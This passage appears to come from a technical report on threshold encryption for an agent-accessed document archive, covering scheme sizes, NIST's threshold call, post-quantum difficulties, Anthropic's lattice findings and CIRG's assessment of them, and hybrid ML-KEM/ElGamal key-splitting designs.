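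Threshold ciphertexts are small. On a standard 256-bit elliptic curve, Shoup and Gennaro's TDH2 scheme needs about 160 bytes to encrypt a document key, plus the label. A partial decryption with its proof takes just under 100 bytes. These sizes follow from the scheme's definition and are the same for five holders or fifty. A fully homomorphic ciphertext often takes hundreds of kilobytes, although it can hold thousands of numbers.

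For an archive, the main drawbacks are therefore the extra machines, the staff needed to maintain them, and the requests that fail when too many holders are offline.

### What is in use

No major protocol or framework for AI agents appears to include threshold encryption as a standard feature. A2A offers only ordinary web security and the experimental MLS option. MCP's specification covers permission to use tools and leaves the encryption of remote traffic to HTTPS. *AgentCrypt* describes prototypes built on LangGraph and Google's Agent Development Kit, which show that developers can add encryption to these frameworks themselves but are not evidence of commercial use.

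Products that advertise threshold keys for agents are usually wallets. They let an agent approve a payment without holding a complete signing key, but they don't encrypt its messages. The market for these wallets is much more mature than the one for threshold encryption. Fireblocks and Dfns, which sell wallet technology to businesses, both have teams with threshold signature proposals in NIST's call.

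Threshold signatures and threshold encryption work in very similar ways. *tBLS* (Bacho, Boldyreva and colleagues, 2026) proposes a signature scheme in which each holder raises a hash of the message to the power of its share, and a combiner interpolates the results. Each holder's calculation is nearly the same as a partial decryption, and the scheme also takes one round. But the result is a signature that anyone may see, so the combiner doesn't learn a secret.

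### NIST's call for threshold schemes

*Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (Brandao, 2026) announced in January 2026 that full submissions would be due in October, but NIST had still not confirmed a deadline by November. Each submission must include open-source code and a performance report, which should make schemes much easier to compare. The call by Brandão and Peralta gathers reference material that may lead to recommendations, so submitting a scheme doesn't make it a standard.

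Most of the seven proposals that list public-key encryption aim to resist quantum computers. Amber and Adamas use lattices, THQC uses error-correcting codes, and Kea uses isogenies. Holocron uses fully homomorphic encryption for its public-key encryption. The teams behind Amber and Holocron have declared patents or pending patents that may apply, which could affect who can use these two schemes.

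Splitting a quantum-resistant key is harder than splitting an ElGamal key. Lattice encryption hides a message with small random errors, and a partial decryption can reveal information about the key through those errors. The key's holders usually add noise to mask these errors, which can require larger ciphertexts. ML-KEM, NIST's main quantum-resistant standard for establishing keys, checks a ciphertext by decrypting it and re-encrypting the result. Shoup and Gennaro's objection to checks that come after decryption applies here, so the holders would have to perform the check jointly without revealing the message. This takes far more work than each holder sending one partial decryption.

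### What the November lattice results change

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published lattice results that its unreleased Claude models had found, including a quantum attack on the mathematics behind two encryption standards. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the attack weakens this mathematics only slightly and that Anthropic sees no risk to security today.

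A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. ML-KEM uses structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make keys smaller and calculations faster. The new attack exploits those patterns. As the problem gets larger, the computation required grows much more slowly than it does for earlier attacks, so larger keys add less security than cryptographers had believed.

However, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that, at the sizes now in use, the attack on ML-KEM needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. The statement is by a group of cryptographers, several of whom saw the results before publication. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

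CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make practical systems easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to quantum-resistant encryption, choosing the highest security level an application can support, and combining schemes that rely on different mathematics.

The results change very little for the company's ElGamal archive, because a large quantum computer would break ElGamal anyway, but they matter more for a future replacement. The homomorphic schemes in the survival study and the document market also use structured lattices, often much larger ones than ML-KEM's. An attack that improves relative to earlier ones as the problem grows could threaten such schemes sooner, but it is not yet known whether it applies to their settings.

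The company doesn't have to wait for a standard threshold scheme. It could split each document's symmetric key into five shares and encrypt each share to a different holder with ordinary ML-KEM. To open a document, three holders would decrypt their shares of that document's key and send them to the recipient. At ML-KEM's highest security level, this would take about 8 kilobytes per document, or 81 megabytes for the archive. This system would be harder to maintain, because writers would need every holder's public key, and replacing a holder or refreshing the shares would mean updating all 10,000 documents instead of one key.

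The company could avoid depending on ML-KEM alone by splitting each document key into two random parts, both needed to recover it. It would protect one part with threshold ElGamal and the other with the five ML-KEM ciphertexts. Someone who copied the archive today could then read it only by breaking both methods or obtaining enough holders' keys for each.
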